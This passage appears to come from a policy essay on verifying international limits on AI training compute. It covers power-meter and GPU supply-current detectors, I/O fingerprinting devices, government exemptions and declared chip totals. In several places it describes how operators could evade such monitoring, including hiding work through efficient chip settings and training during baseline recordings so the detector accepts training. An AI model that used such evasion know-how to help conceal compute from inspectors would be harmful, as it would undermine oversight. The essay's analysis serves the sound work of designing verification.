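Inspectors might learn something from outside the chips by measuring electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied how much hidden work a power meter could miss. Suppose a machine can do 100 units of work a day, its operator declares 50, and each unit uses between 1 and 2 kilowatt-hours depending on the settings. An honest operator might use 100 kilowatt-hours to do the declared 50 units. A dishonest one could use the most efficient settings and do 50 hidden units as well, with the same meter reading.

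The hidden work must also fit into the time left over, but using less precise numbers makes that limit weaker because chips process them faster. Nvidia's A100 can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers as on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so half a day could be enough for 100 hidden units.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work inspectors could miss. With only a power meter, inspectors could, at worst, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, and a dishonest operator could actually hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' settings, the upper limit fell to 0.059 times declared capacity under the strictest conditions.

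Even 0.059 is a lot in a large fleet. For a company with a million of the chips in the invented example, it comes to 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to finish the run in 98 days. That is the most computing inspectors could fail to rule out, and a company would find it very hard to train one model in the gaps between a million chips' other jobs. But inspectors would still need other checks besides power meters.

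Electrical measurements look more promising for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip and recorded its readings during permitted work. A program then flagged readings that differed from these. It detected all 188 scored episodes in which training was hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

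However, the method depends on the operator being honest while inspectors make the baseline recordings on its chips. An operator who secretly trains a model during this period can teach the program to accept training. In one test, 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recordings was enough to hide one kind of evasion completely, and the program raised no alarm. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector, so a large data centre run by a determined government would be much harder to monitor this way.

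*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, which is to put a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device would calculate short fingerprints of everything that passed and send only those to the inspectors, while the company kept the original data. Later the inspectors could pick fingerprints at random, and the company would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

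This could help with copied weights, because moving a terabyte out of the building would create a record. But the device still exists only as a design. It would also work only if guards and cameras stopped anyone from adding a secret cable or carrying out a disk, and it would not directly prevent secret work inside the cluster.

### Warning that the state is taking over

Company inspections would be most useful as a warning if a government suddenly needed many more chips. Inspectors with cameras in a data centre would notice 100,000 chips leaving, or soldiers taking over the building. Auditors could also check cloud companies' records of how much compute each customer receives. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes such audits for foreign customers, and they would work equally well for a defence ministry. Auditors would need to combine records from several companies,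 since a customer can split its work among them.

The warning would have to come quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of fresh plutonium within a month, but a government that took 100,000 chips at the start of the hypothetical training run would have completed 40 per cent of it by then. Inspectors would therefore need cameras or sensors that reported continuously, because monthly visits would be too slow.

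Even continuous monitoring would miss several ways for a government to gain computing power. The government could also copy a company's model instead of training its own. An agreement could require notice of this, but would depend on both the company and the government reporting it, or on a device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose. If the company had published the model's weights, the government could download them.

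A government could also buy new chips and install them at its own sites. Those chips would never have been commercial, so there would be nothing to withdraw. Production is growing fast enough to make this realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to a related weakness in relying on cloud companies to report their customers, since some organisations run their own computers.

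Routine government use would make the warnings harder to interpret. The American military already rents commercial computing for many purposes, and a rival who saw the amount change would not know whether the cause was a logistics system or a new AI model. Company inspections would therefore provide good evidence of a sudden, large transfer but poor evidence of a gradual build-up.

### A limit on what any country builds

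Defenders of an exemption could argue that a limit on companies would also restrain governments. The American military gets its most capable models from companies. If those companies could not train anything above the limit, the military would have nothing stronger to buy. Company engineers also have much of the expertise a government project would need.

This would probably hold for a while, but the agreement would weaken it. Once companies had to stop at the limit, a government data centre would be the only legal place to train a stronger model. That would give companies that wanted to continue a reason to work there under contract, and a government that feared its rivals a reason to invite them. The agreement would then move the most advanced work to places the inspectors couldn't inspect.

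Another defence of inspecting only companies is that inspecting governments too could still miss hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, but had found the data centres for only 15 per cent. Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but a cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government hid its chips, outsiders could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also says that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out training in secret data centres.

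Under universal inspection, a government that wanted a secret cluster would have to keep it small, disguise its power supply and trust everyone who worked there, any of whom might report it. A large violation would therefore be slow and risky. If the government were exempt, it could legally build a cluster of any size in the open, and its employees would have no violation to report.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, limiting compute for military AI and leaving other development alone. That would at least address the systems rival governments fear most. But it would also require a line between military and civilian work, and a government could train a general model as a civilian project and then give it to the army. A limit on the size of training runs, whoever carries them out, avoids this problem.

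### If one government project did the most advanced work

Inspecting companies would lose most of its value if a country moved its most advanced AI development into a single government project. Belfield's proposed partnership between companies and allied governments would be such a project, and it would be exempt from inspection if the agreement counted it as state AI.

A government could take over OpenAI's and Anthropic's training and still leave companies with most of the chips, in data centres running as before. Epoch AI found that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. Inspectors would have more sites than they could easily visit, and the computers there would mainly run older models or copies of what the government project had released.

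Such a project would have an advantage if rivals could inspect it. Scher and Thiergart argue that putting AI chips in fewer places makes monitoring easier, because there are fewer buildings to monitor and secure and fewer countries have to cooperate. They designed their methods for a world where governments take part in the main AI projects. Consolidation would therefore strengthen an agreement that covered governments but undermine one that covered only companies.

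The agreement could cover projects based on their number of chips or the size of their training runs, regardless of who owns them. Otherwise, a government could remove the most important project from inspection by changing its ownership.

### Whether partial inspection would grow

Baker makes the best case for starting with an incomplete system. Every strong system for verifying nuclear agreements followed a weaker one. Nuclear inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's civil plants. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker thinks a limited system for AI could establish legal powers and working methods that governments could extend quickly when they had the will.

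The argument that inspecting companies would help develop inspection methods is convincing. Engineers could try sensors and network devices at commercial sites, where a mistake would expose a company's secrets but not a military's. Inspectors would learn how a data centre normally operates. Governments that later wanted to inspect state clusters would then have equipment that had already been tested, which the United States and Russia did not have when they ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002.

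There is less reason to expect trust to follow. The voluntary nuclear offers are the closest precedent, and they did not grow into fuller inspection. The IAEA spent less than half as much inspection time in the five nuclear-weapon states in 2019 as in 1986. Baker's own history helps to explain why. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite being inspected, governments greatly strengthened inspections in states without nuclear weapons. Iraq had broken its promise, and the system had visibly failed. A government that used an exemption to build powerful AI would break no promise, so there might never be an obvious failure to force a change.

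Cooperation may also need trust at the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them studied American nuclear-safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing and found that sharing complex technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The most useful AI checks are similarly complex.

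An agreement that covered only companies would be more likely to expand to state AI if it included the next steps from the start. For example, it could commit governments to declare their own chips by a certain date, or to reopen negotiations if a state project passed a certain size. The experience of the nuclear-weapon states suggests that, without such terms, the state's exemption would last.

### Repairs and what rivals would have to accept

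The least demanding fix would be for governments to publish their withdrawals from inspection, as Britain does each year for nuclear material. For AI, a government would announce when it took over commercial chips, how many and for how long, and whenever a company gave it a model's weights. It would not have to explain the purpose. Rival governments would have to accept that their own notices might reveal a military build-up during a crisis, when they would most want to hide it. The notices would be useful only if they came out within days, and they would not cover chips that a government had bought for itself.

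Governments could go further and promise that a data centre, once listed, would stay under inspection for as long as its chips worked. India accepted a similar rule for its listed reactors in exchange for foreign fuel. Such a promise would have stopped the government in the invented example from taking the extra 100,000 chips, so it would have needed the full 145 days. Each government would have to give up a reserve of computing power that it might want in a war, so it would probably demand something in return, such as access to imported chips. The promise would also lose value unless it covered new data centres. If a country's stock of chips tripled in a year, a complete list from January would cover only a third of its chips by December.

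A declared total for state compute would do more to support a limit. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can check a cap on how many chips a country owns without learning what the chips do. They need only the declaration and a way to look for undeclared clusters. With a reliable total, rivals could calculate how quickly a government could finish a given training run. In the example, a government with 100,000 chips would finish in 145 days at the earliest.

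Rivals would have to disclose where their military data centres are, which would make those sites easier to attack. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. It would be harder to ensure that the declared number of chips was accurate. If a government could hide up to 100,000 chips, a declared total of 100,000 might be only half the true number, while a declared total of two million would be less than 5 per cent too low. Inspectors could reduce the error by tracking new chips from the factory, since a single company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three make the special memory they need. But this would not account for older chips that had already disappeared.

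Governments could also agree not to mix commercial and military work at the same site, which would make several of the technical checks more reliable. For example, Kimpson's method needs recordings of all the permitted work, and an operator could not easily provide them for a secret military job. If the operator left the job out, it would set off alarms whenever it ran. If the operator included it, inspectors would have to accept a pattern they could not explain and that might come from forbidden training.

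Separate sites would be expensive, because armed forces could no longer use ordinary commercial cloud services for secret work and would have to buy or reserve more chips of their own. This would put more chips outside inspection, so rivals would probably accept separation only with a declared total of chips. A company could also still deliver the same weights to both sites, so separate buildings would not keep the models apart.

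The most demanding solution would be to let inspectors check state clusters without learning their secrets, as the American and Russian "information barrier" was meant to allow for plutonium. Scher and Thiergart describe one method that requires no access to code. Technicians would divide a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to monitor them. A military could then use existing models and still show that it was not training a very large new one.

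Rivals would have to accept foreign inspectors and equipment inside some of their most secret buildings. They would also lose some legitimate uses, since slow connections could prevent work with images and video, which armed forces need for drones and satellites. If inspectors wanted to re-run the work, governments would have to give them even more access. Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

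With the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. But it would be less useful at a military site than at a company, which has to send its results to customers. An army could train and use a model inside one closed network, so the device would have to surround the whole network. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of further work. The main exceptions were physical inspections and chip counts, so governments could agree on a declared total of chips well before they could rely on confidential checks.
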